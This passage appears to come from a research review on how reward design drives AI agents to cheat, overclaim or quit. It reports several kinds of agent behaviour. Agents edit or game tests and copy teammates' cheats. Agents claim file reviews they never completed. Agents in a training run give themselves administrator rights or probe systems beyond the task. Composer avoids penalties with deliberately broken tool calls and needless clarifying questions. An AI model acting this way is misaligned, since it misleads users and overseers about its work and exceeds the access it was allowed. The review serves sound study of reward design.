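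Agents running gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence, which told team members that their code would be labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record but not the sentence.

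The agent learns from that sentence that correct code won't be accepted, because it fails the faulty test. The ban on cheating and the ABORT option stayed in place. Of all the changes in these experiments, this one is the closest to changing the reward, because it changes what the agent knows about scoring but not what it is supposed to do.

Other experiments changed what an agent could see of its teammates' results:

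- When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4% of agents that saw only honest work.
- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated. With an empty record none did.
- A note from an honest teammate that had aborted hardly helped. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it.

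These results fit an agent that does whatever seems to get accepted, but Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat also shows the agent a way to pass that it might not have worked out alone. Acceptance alone is a poor explanation for why most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected.

The experiments measure honest reporting less directly than cheating. Vaid counts an agent as honest if it writes ABORT or if it submits correct code and lets it fail, so the 93% of lone agents that didn't cheat includes agents that may never have told anyone about the faulty test. The exception is Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models behaved very differently under the same instructions and temptation, which suggests that training matters. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and did not train any models.

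*The Troy Moment* (2026) keeps an impossible task fixed and varies the wording, the available actions and what the agent hears about peers, punishment and authority. It has the same limit as the other experiments of this kind, which can show what makes a trained model cheat but not what reward would have produced a different model.

### Reports of work that never happened

An agent can also falsely report success without altering a test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench from five achievable file-review tasks. The agents had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a set of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. The files fit within each model's context window.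 The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to lie.

Smyth and colleagues compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Twelve models still left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent admitted the gap in 19.6% of those incomplete runs. In the other 80.4%, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

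Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, which show what the gaps cost the user.

| What happened in the run | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left a gap and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left a gap and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

As the second row shows, a grader that only counted the defects listed in each report would score the honest incomplete runs lowest, below the runs that lied about their coverage. Honesty didn't cause those misses, since agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. But training on such a score could still discourage admissions as well as poor reviews.

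Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents behave this way because finishing a task takes more effort as the task grows, while claiming to have finished still takes little. Suppose that on a short task, a thorough review always earns 1, minus 0.1 for effort, for a net reward of 0.9. Skimming subtracts only 0.05 for effort, but the grader catches the false claim 20% of the time and then gives no reward, so skimming nets 0.75 on average, less than the thorough review. If the task grows until a thorough review subtracts 0.4 for effort, its net reward falls to 0.6, below the 0.75 that skimming still earns with the same grader.

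This would fit a finding they cite from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, but the two findings may be compatible. Honest success is impossible on every ImpossibleBench task, so a harder original only makes cheating harder, because the agent has to understand more code to cheat. On METR's tasks, extra difficulty makes honest work harder.

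But greater coverage didn't make the reports honest. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required half of the agents to delegate work to helper agents. These agents covered more files, but when they still left a gap, 83 to 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. If the agents were weighing the effort of the remaining work against the risk of a false claim, one would expect more of those with a single file left to read it.

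False reports also occur outside benchmarks built to provoke them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 unfaithful claims, 69.3% of its collection, as overstating what the agent had achieved. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the requested change was tracking. The agent had passed the tests honestly, so a grader that relied on them would have rewarded it for an unfinished task.

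Reward may not be needed to explain some false reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools had failed to return a value. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases. Almost all of these cases occurred when the tool's response didn't indicate that it had failed. Agents that were told of the failure reported it honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest replies by about a factor of ten. None of the nine production prompts in the study included instructions for handling a tool failure. As with the exit in ImpossibleBench, the models behaved much better once they had a clear way to report failure, even without a new reward for using it.

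### What models learned during training

The best evidence about reward itself comes from OpenAI's review of the training runs behind the research model in the July incident. Some of the training tasks were accidentally impossible. In May 2026, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files but had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to compromise one of the few systems it could reach.

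Other attempts succeeded and earned rewards. One agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Another had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and found a way to copy it. OpenAI found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing became more common over a training run.

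This pattern matches the arithmetic for a grader that checks only results. But the evidence is observational and comes from one developer, and OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July. Models also become more capable during training, so the model might have probed more as it got better at probing. OpenAI did not report a comparison run in which the agents could earn credit for stopping, though it has since been expanding its use of graders that reward stopping.

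Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes overclaiming either, but they describe two ways it could. In the first, graders can't tell finished work from a convincing claim, so they reward both. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports, so the grader never has to tell the two apart. The model could then learn either to finish tasks or to announce that it has finished, and the difference would show only later, on longer tasks. A better grader would fix the first problem, but it would help with the second only if the developer also added training tasks on which the model might claim more than it has done.

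According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by o3, a 2025 model, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They say OpenAI reported reducing these claims by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. They might have been worse without the change, and the benchmark tests a different kind of admission. All its tasks are feasible, so an honest agent has to admit that it skipped a file it could have read. Rewarding an agent for reporting that a file is missing may not teach it to do that.

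## How credit for stopping gets exploited, and why users complain of lazy agents

An agent has little reason to stop unless failure is penalized, and a penalty makes stopping attractive even if the developer never meant to reward it. Suppose a working patch earns 1, a bad patch loses 1 and a reply without a patch earns 0. An agent with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average by trying, so it gains 0.6 on average by ending the task in any way that doesn't count as a failure.

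Sometimes the developer wants the agent to stop. When a patch has only a 20% chance of working, an honest "I can't do this" is probably more useful to the user than the patch. But the grader in this example gives 0 to every reply without a patch, whether or not the reply is honest. An agent exploits such a grader when it chooses an ending that looks honest or careful in order to avoid a likely loss. For example, a clarifying question helps the user if the instructions are ambiguous. If they are clear and the agent asks only to avoid losing points on a bad patch, the question wastes the user's time, even though it may be worded just as politely and sensibly. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the agent would still ask if a bad patch carried no penalty.

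### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

Cursor found two such exploits in its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer partly on its work for real users. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the updated model. It can release a new version about every five hours.

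The first exploit involved tool calls, the formatted requests through which Composer reads files and runs commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

A model can learn a behaviour from examples that its training ignores. Jackson and colleagues don't spell out the mechanism, but it is probably that the probabilities of all possible endings must add up to 100%. Suppose that on a hard task Composer writes a bad patch 94% of the time, a working patch 1% of the time and a broken tool call 5% of the time. If penalties cut bad patches to 40% and the other two endings keep their proportions, working patches rise to 10% and broken calls to 50%. On an easy task, where working patches start at 55% and broken calls at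 5%, most of the gain goes to working patches. Broken calls would therefore grow fastest on the tasks that the model usually fails, which fits what Cursor saw.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call loses 1, like a bad patch, the agent with a 20% chance of success does better to try, since trying loses only 0.6 on average. The fix was simple because a deliberately broken tool call is never the right response, so penalising it would not discourage good behaviour.

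The second exploit was harder to deal with. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing. But Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses", so Composer would have edited less and less if left alone.

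A better reward stops favoring questions once an edit is likely enough to be good. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0, that threshold is 50%. A model trained on this reward would replace edits below the threshold with questions but keep the rest, because replacing those would lower its reward. Cursor's reward had no such threshold, so Composer could always gain by editing a little less.

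Jackson and colleagues don't say what the quirk was, but a sensible-looking reward can have the same effect. Suppose a developer rewards the share of edits that users keep, and the model makes ten edits. Five each have a 90% chance of being kept and the other five each have a 50% chance, so the expected score is 70%. If the model replaces the five risky edits with questions, its expected score rises to 90%, but the user gets an average of 4.5 good edits instead of 7. The model can keep raising its score by dropping the riskiest remaining edit, as long as some edits are riskier than others. Rewarding each good edit instead of the share would restore the turning point, because giving up a good edit would lower the model's reward.

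Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because users who want to get something done will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Users are probably more likely to object to bad code than to needless questions, since each question can look reasonable to the person who receives it. In this case the problem showed up in the overall editing rate.

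The account is short and gives little detail on how common either exploit became, so it is weak evidence about how often other developers run into the same problem. It is much better evidence about the cause, because Cursor could identify the rule that rewarded each behaviour and change it. The broken calls also suggest that a model can learn to base its behaviour on how likely it is to succeed. The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly changed their behaviour when the instructions stated a penalty, but Composer, which was trained with the penalties, learned to avoid the tasks it was likely to fail.

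### An agent that does nothing

A benchmark can reward inaction in much the same way. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable airline ticket. The grader checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. For these requests the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also leaves it in the right state.

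Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty-response agent couldn't look up a booking or interpret the ticket rules, two of the skills the tasks should test.

τ-bench is a test, but the same grader would cause trouble as a training reward. Suppose an agent can't tell in advance which requests it should turn down. Doing nothing earns it 0.38 on average. If it makes a real attempt at every task and handles half of the forbidden requests correctly, it has to succeed on about 31% of the permitted ones before trying pays as well as silence. An agent that starts below that level earns more by going silent, and it then misses the practice that might have raised its success rate.

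Under this grader, even a capable agent gets the same reward for saying nothing as for explaining the ticket rules to the customer. If training also penalizes token use, as Cursor's does, the agent gets a higher reward for saying nothing.

Zhu and colleagues turned this flaw and others into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. For graders that compare states, the checklist requires an expected result too complex for trivial changes to produce. A forbidden request can't meet that condition because the right result is no change, so the grader has to check something else, such as whether the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the correct reason for refusing. A developer can also find the flaw easily by running an agent that does nothing and checking its score. Such checks seem worthwhile, since Zhu and colleagues found some problem with the task design of seven of the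 ten popular benchmarks they assessed.

### What users mean by "lazy"

Many users complain that AI products have become lazy, but they use the word for several different problems. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected complaints from Reddit over about two days in August 2026. A user of Perplexity, an AI search service, called its answers lazy because they had become much shorter. A ChatGPT subscriber complained of using up a five-hour allowance for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, in less than an hour. The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026) collected other complaints, including one about an agent that couldn't cancel a phone subscription because the website's defences against bots had blocked it.

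All of these users got less work out of a product than they expected, but the design of a training reward can explain only some of the problems.

| What the user sees | How a training reward could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops before the task is done | Stopping pays more than carrying on, or effort costs too much | A lower effort setting, or software that loses the agent's earlier reasoning |
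| The agent asks needless questions or seeks needless permission | A bad edit loses reward and a question doesn't | A rule in its instructions that requires confirmation |
| The agent refuses a harmless request | The grader penalises harmful replies more reliably than needless refusals | A separate filter that blocks the request |
| Answers become shorter | Training penalises length | An instruction to be brief |
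| The user runs out of allowance, or a website blocks the agent | It couldn't | Usage limits, prices and defences against bots |

It can be hard for users to tell why an agent keeps asking for permission. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI used to train its models on a single policy for when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. It trained GPT-5.4 to follow OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and, for other actions, any confirmation policy the developer includes in its instructions. Two products that use the same model can therefore ask for permission at very different rates, and a user may be annoyed by questions that the developer wanted the agent to ask.

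Refusals are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 to detect dangerous computer security requests, and acknowledges that they will block some harmless or borderline uses. It had reduced false alarms since Fable 5 launched, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Changing the language model's reward would not affect requests that a classifier has blocked.

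One of the Reddit complaints comes close to a controlled comparison. A user thought a DeepSeek model performed badly through another company's software but well through DeepSeek's own service. If both used the same weights, training can't explain the difference. Training could still explain why both versions disappointed another user, but a recent change is usually needed to explain a complaint that a product has recently become worse.

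### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

The best-documented complaints of this kind concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In early April 2026, a report attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, argued that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, the analysis covered more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls.

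*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a report whose main finding was that, between late February and early March, Claude went from reading several files before it changed anything to editing almost at once. Claw Times reports that reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2. The report also counted "stop-hook violations", in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. According to TechRadar, these rose from zero in early March to around 10 a day.

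The report blamed shallow thinking, which it said makes Claude fall back on "the cheapest action available", such as editing without reading or stopping without finishing. This resembles the argument that an agent quits because the likely reward for further work doesn't justify the effort. But the report described a change in how much the finished model thought before acting, which a developer can adjust with a setting, without retraining.

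Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave Anthropic's first response on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He said that one update had hidden Claude's reasoning from users without reducing it. Hidden reasoning doesn't appear in the stored transcripts, so anyone analyzing them could mistake it for missing reasoning. Cherny also confirmed two changes that did affect how much Claude thought. From February 9, Claude Opus 4.6 set its own thinking time. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium, which Cherny described as the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

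Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| A bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
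| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

All three were in the software around the model, not in a training reward, and developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models were not to blame.

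That conclusion is probably right about most of the sudden decline, but the three changes don't fully explain the AMD report. The brevity instruction came after the report was published, and the bug could have affected only the last few days of March. That leaves the effort setting, which Anthropic changed on March 4. However, the report estimated that Claude's thinking was already about 67% shallower by late February. One possible explanation, from Cherny's reply, is the February switch that let Claude decide how long to think, but Anthropic didn't list it among the causes in its later account.

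Users also disagreed about whether the effort setting solved the problem. One commenter on Hacker News hadn't had a terrible session since setting effort to the maximum. Another still saw Claude rush to finish at high effort, and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Nolan quotes a research manager at Microsoft who found Claude Code sloppy even at maximum effort. These accounts are consistent with a tendency learned in training, but they don't establish one. That would require comparing two versions of the model that differ only in the reward used in training, on the same tasks with the same software and settings.

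The AMD report also has weaknesses. It came from a single team's work. According to a passage from the report included in Hacker News' *Issue* thread, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the report by analysing its own session logs, so the model was evaluating its own behaviour. The report counts stop-hook violations per day, and that count would rise if the team simply used Claude more. A person who claimed authorship of the report shared the script behind the count and described it as a guard against certain phrases. Such a script can count how often Claude proposes to stop, but it can't easily determine whether stopping was reasonable.

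Even so, users noticed problems that Anthropic's tests had missed. The company began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its staff's own use of the product, and it had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Many complaints that begin at about the same time, especially with dated logs, are therefore fairly good evidence that something has changed, but poor evidence of what changed, because users can't see the software, the settings or the training.

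It is even weaker evidence of motive. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had deliberately made Claude worse to save it. According to Nolan, a spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. Anthropic said it lowered the effort setting because of long delays, and mentioned that this also helped users stay within their limits. Lower effort saves computing power whatever the reason for choosing it, so the drop in quality can't show why Anthropic lowered the setting. Some users remained unconvinced after Anthropic's explanation, and Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions.

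### How often models ask needless questions

Complaints also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many satisfied users said nothing. OpenAI has measured one relevant behaviour directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) defines "confirmation hacking" as seeking needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. The researchers had another model label replies from real ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed, and counted the cases.

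| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking needless confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |

GPT-5.4 asked a needless question in about one of every 5,700 replies and falsely claimed to have completed a task in about one of every 390. On these figures, false claims of completion are nearly 15 times as common as needless questions in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

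The figures are probably less informative about agents. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, along with any conversation that had a file attached. These groups would include most of the long coding tasks on which users complain of early stopping. An agent also has more opportunities to put off a risky step than a chatbot answering a single question, so its rate could be much higher.

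The figures also don't show why needless questions became less common. The rates of the behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during these periods, so either a change in training or a change in the instructions may have reduced the questions.

The same method can predict how often a model will behave a certain way before it is released. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. For GPT-5.4, this predicted 22.6 needless questions per 100,000 replies, reasonably close to the 17.6 OpenAI later measured. Williams and colleagues also adapted the method to coding agents, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. A second model imitated the results of the agent's tool calls. When it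 had enough information about the original work, a model asked to spot the real record did little better than chance. A developer could use such a simulation to check, before release, whether a new reward makes an agent ask more questions.

But a model can also ask too few questions. The GPT-5.4 system card counts requests for unnecessary confirmation among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI tracks. It also reports results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, where GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 did. This made its replies more precise when it already had enough information, but it became worse at asking for information that might be missing. Its overall score fell from 63.3% to 62.6%, while its score on the subset called HealthBench Consensus rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. A developer who tracked only needless questions would have seen an improvement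 and missed the decline in asking for missing information, so it makes sense to also count the necessary questions a model fails to ask.

For refusals, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) already compares how safely each model handles harmful requests with how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats, so its better safety score can't have come simply from refusing more.

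That comparison covers requests on sensitive topics, which have little to do with whether an agent gives up on a difficult bug. The card also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for higher-severity misaligned behaviour, but a needless question would hardly count as higher-severity. To measure giving up in the same two-sided way, a developer would need tasks known in advance to be possible or impossible. It could then report how often the agent abandons the possible ones and how often it admits it can't do the impossible ones.

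## How much an honest "I cannot do this" should earn

An honest admission must earn more than a false claim of success, but little enough that the agent keeps trying. A simple model gives both limits and shows why, for some tasks, no amount of credit meets both.

### The permissible range

Suppose a real attempt costs the agent $e$ in reward and succeeds with probability $p$. If the attempt fails, the agent notices and either admits it or falsely claims success. It can also do either of these at the start, without working. Success earns 1. An admission earns $a$ even if the agent never tried, because the grader doesn't check. (Auditing some admissions would make giving up pay less.)

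A false claim of success earns $1 - d(1+\lambda)$ on average, where $d$ is the probability of detection and $\lambda$ is the error penalty. An honest "I cannot do this" has to earn more than that.

An agent that works, and admits it when the work fails, earns $p + (1-p)a - e$ on average. An agent that gives up at once earns $a$. Working pays more if $p(1-a) > e$, because a successful attempt gains the agent only $1-a$ over what it could have had for nothing. The credit therefore has to satisfy

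$$1 - d(1+\lambda) \;<\; a \;<\; 1 - \frac{e}{p}$$

Such a credit exists only if $d(1+\lambda)$ exceeds $e/p$. The table uses an error penalty of 0.5 and an effort cost of 0.1.

| Chance of success $p$ | Detection probability $d$ | Credit must be above | Credit must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.00 (no credit works) |
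| 0.10 | 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.00 |

In the third row, no amount of credit gets the agent to try the task. Below 0.10 it earns most by claiming success immediately, and above 0.10 by giving up immediately. Raising the detection probability to 0.9 restores a range of credits for which the agent tries the task and admits failure, but every credit in that range is negative. The agent would then lose a little for admitting failure and more, on average, for lying about it.

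For a given credit $a$, the agent tries only tasks where its chance of success is above $e/(1-a)$. If effort reduces the reward by $e = 0.1$, this threshold is 10% when admissions earn nothing, 20% at a credit of 0.5 and 50% at 0.8. At 0.9 or more, the agent never tries. As the credit rises, the agent first gives up on the tasks it is least likely to complete, so a developer who wants it to attempt hard problems should keep the credit low, just far enough above the lower limit to allow for an overestimate of $d$.

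The better the grader detects false success, the lower the credit for an honest "I cannot do this" can be. The monitors in ImpossibleBench caught between 42% and 65% of cheats on software projects. With an error penalty of 0.5, the credit would have to be above 0.37 at 42% detection but only above about 0.03 at 65%. A larger penalty also lowers the minimum credit. At a detection probability of 0.6, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.25 lowers it as much as raising the detection probability to 0.9 would. But a larger penalty also does more harm whenever the grader mistakes a genuine success for a false one.

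The calculation assumes one credit for every task, so that credit has to be high enough for the tasks where cheating is hardest to detect. The same monitors caught 86% or more of cheats on single functions, where a credit of zero would have been enough. If the developer sets the credit at 0.37 for every task because of the software projects, the agent will also abandon single functions where its chance of success is below about 16%, instead of 10%. Varying the credit by task would avoid this.

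### What effort costs an agent

The penalty for effort is usually a penalty on length, which the developer chooses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty that depends on the effort the user requests, on a scale from 1 to 100. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes the model, subtracts an amount from the reward in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens, up to a cap. The penalty per token falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. If $p(\ell)$ is the chance of solving a problem after $\ell$ tokens and $c$ is the penalty per token, the best length is where $p'(\ell) = c$, because there one more token adds as much expected success as it adds to the penalty.

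That derivation has no credit for admitting failure. Adding one changes the expected reward to $p(\ell) + (1-p(\ell))a - c\ell$, and the best length is then where

$$(1-a)\,p'(\ell) = c$$

A credit of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the penalty per token. It shortens the agent's attempts even on tasks where it doesn't give up at once, which can greatly reduce accuracy on hard problems. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of difficult mathematics problems, increasing DeepSeek's effort setting from 25 to 100 roughly tripled response length and raised accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%.

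*Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval*, a 2026 study of a model that searches for images in several steps, gives an idea of how large a per-step penalty can be before it does harm. A penalty of 0.02 per step shortened the searches and left accuracy about the same, while 0.05 reduced accuracy. Over five steps, the total penalty would be 0.10 at the lower rate and 0.25 at the higher one. For an agent with a 30% chance of success, the highest permissible credit would fall from 0.67 to 0.17.

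It also matters which attempts are penalized for length. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, penalizes length only when the agent succeeds. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), on training a model to judge code, also exempts failed attempts, as well as successes on problems that the model rarely solves. Applying its penalty continuously instead reduced the median response from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) relaxes the penalty for correct answers to hard problems but applies it in full to wrong answers. The table shows the highest permissible credit if the penalty is 0.1.

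| Which attempts pay | Upper limit on the credit | At $p = 0.3$ | At $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1 - e/p$ | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Only failures | $1 - e(1-p)/p$ | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Only successes | $1 - e$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the agent is penalized for computation only when it succeeds, the limit doesn't depend on the chance of success, so the agent has no reason to abandon long shots. This looks like the easiest way to widen the range. The drawback is that a failing agent has no reason to stop, and the developer still has to pay for the computation. The developer can reduce that computation without penalizing the agent for it. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) trains coding agents on the early part of each attempt, using a prediction of the final reward. This used 52.7% fewer tokens than training on complete attempts and reached a slightly higher success rate.

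Hard limits on time or tokens affect the reward only when the agent reaches them. FrogNano's agent earns only 0.5 for solving a task if it hits a limit along the way. If that scheme also gave more than 0.5 for an admission, the agent would earn more by giving up than by solving the task after hitting a limit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) is harsher, scoring an overlong response at −1 and a wrong answer at 0. This was meant to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly, but it also means that a model near the limit scores better by submitting a wrong answer than by thinking past the limit.

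### When the agent misjudges its chances

The model also assumes the agent knows $p$. Training reinforces whatever earned more on average, so the agent doesn't have to calculate $p$, but it does have to tell promising tasks from hopeless ones. Suppose it has a 50% chance on half of its tasks and a 2% chance on the rest, with an effort cost of 0.1 and a credit of 0.7. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart works on the promising half. If it can't, its average chance on any task is 26%, and trying would earn more than giving up only if the credit were below 0.62, so it earns more by giving up on everything.

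*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost 1, and the credit for "I don't know" varied between runs. The table includes the answer threshold each credit implies.

| Credit | Answer threshold | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstains | Qwen (4 billion parameters) abstains |
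|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before this training, with no option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. It switched from answering nearly everything to declining most questions as the threshold passed that figure, roughly as expected of a model that can't tell which questions it will get wrong. Qwen started at 67.5% and changed more gradually. At a credit of 0.3, about 82% of the answers it still gave were right, so it was better than chance at declining questions it would have got wrong. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions, but they show that a credit that suits one model can make another decline most questions.

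The threshold formula can also fail badly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) varied the credit for abstaining in a similar scheme that gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Raising the credit from −1 to −0.9 moves the threshold only from 0 to 5%, yet the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Raising it further to 0 made little difference. One possible reason is that standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make a small advantage over a wrong answer count as much as a large one.

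An agent also has to recognise when its work has failed, and many don't. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents that had finished a task to estimate the chance that they had succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate, but the true rate was 22%. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the most accurate estimates.

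If an agent doesn't notice a failure, it submits the work as a success and the grader treats it like a lie. Suppose the agent with a 30% chance of success, a detection probability of 0.6 and a permissible credit range of 0.10 to 0.67 never notices its failures. Working then earns it 0.27 on average, so any credit above 0.27 makes it give up. Raising detection to 0.9 lowers the average to about −0.05, and the agent would give up even for a credit of zero. Better detection allows a lower credit but also penalizes honest mistakes more often, so it works best for agents that can check their own work. Training may help agents do this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent's confidence at each step on the outcomes of attempts that GRPO already collects, and made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of whether it would succeed.

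The chance of success also changes during training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths problems, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was 70.1% accurate at the start, so answering should score better on average than "I don't know" only if the penalty is below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, two runs ended with the model answering no more than a fifth of the problems. But with a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the limit, it kept answering.

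The likely explanation is that the model's accuracy improved until answering earned more reward than admitting it could not. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles where one verdict earned a sure reward, even when it was wrong, and the other earned a reward only if the model supported it with a valid certificate. They compared this with a lottery that rewarded the second verdict at random, at the model's starting success rate, so getting better at the puzzles did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs where the sure reward was initially the better choice, the model kept giving honest verdicts in five of the runs with real checking and in none of the lottery runs.

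This suggests starting training with a low credit and raising it once the agent has improved. On harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded the model only for valid certificates, then introduced the guaranteed reward. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs, while models offered the guaranteed reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this schedule with credit for "I don't know".

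They also found that models can learn to give a highly rewarded verdict even when it is wrong. Two coding models could either declare a program correct, for a guaranteed reward, or report a bug with an input that exposed it. When bug reports initially earned three times the guaranteed reward on average, the models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, a large reward for admitting that an impossible task cannot be done might lead models to say the same of possible tasks.

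### What exams show

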